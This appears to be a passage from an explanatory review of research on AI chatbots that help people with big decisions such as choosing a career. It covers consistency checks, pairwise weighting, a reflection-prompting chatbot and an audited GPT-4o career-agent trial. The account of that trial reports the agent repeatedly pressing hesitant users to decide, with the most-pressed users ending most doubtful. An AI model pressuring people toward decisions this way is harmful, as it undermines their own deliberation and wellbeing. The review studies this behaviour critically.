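Testers should repeat each request, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The small improvement is especially useful if the adviser has called Music and Law equally good, because the adviser should then recommend the improved Law. An adviser could pass every check and still rely on a bad forecast, so someone also has to compare its scores with what happens to real musicians and lawyers.

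### Which steps researchers have tested

The evidence is strongest for giving people the facts and helping them weigh the options, as patient decision aids do, although the trials concern medical choices and mostly don't involve chatbots. Researchers have also measured how reversed order and pushback affect models' answers. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) tests systems that compare criteria in pairs, calculate explicit weights and check them for consistency. For example, if friendship counts twice as much as achievement, and achievement three times as much as pleasure, friendship should count six times as much as pleasure. This check can catch careless weights, but it can't show whether consistent weights are the person's own.

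Some evidence on prompting people about what they have overlooked comes from *Reflecti-Mate* (Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of 128 people who were each facing a big decision. One chatbot tracked whether they had discussed feelings and values, outside circumstances and past experience, and asked about whatever they had neglected. It gave no advice. People felt that it supported rounded reflection better than a chatbot without this tracking. The study measured their language and their opinions of the chatbot, not what they decided.

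The trial that Nepal and colleagues audited randomly assigned people to spend four days reflecting on their careers with the GPT-4o agent or answering nearly identical questions in a written survey. In the larger of its two studies, those who used the agent ended slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. The people the agent pressed most often to decide had the most doubts at the end. The pressure may not have caused the doubt, because the agent asked again when people hesitated, and doubtful people probably hesitated more. Praise had no clear link to any outcome. Nepal and colleagues suggest limiting demands for a decision and accepting it when someone declines to make one.

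Nobody has yet tested whether break-even points help people choose a career, whether chatbots can correctly identify why a comparison is unsettled, or whether Wang's set of reward models would work in practice. The full procedure is also untested. A trial could randomly give people a plain recommendation, a break-even point or both, and ask them a year later which trade-offs they would now accept. Their answers would need careful interpretation, since a year in an orchestra may have changed a person's weights.
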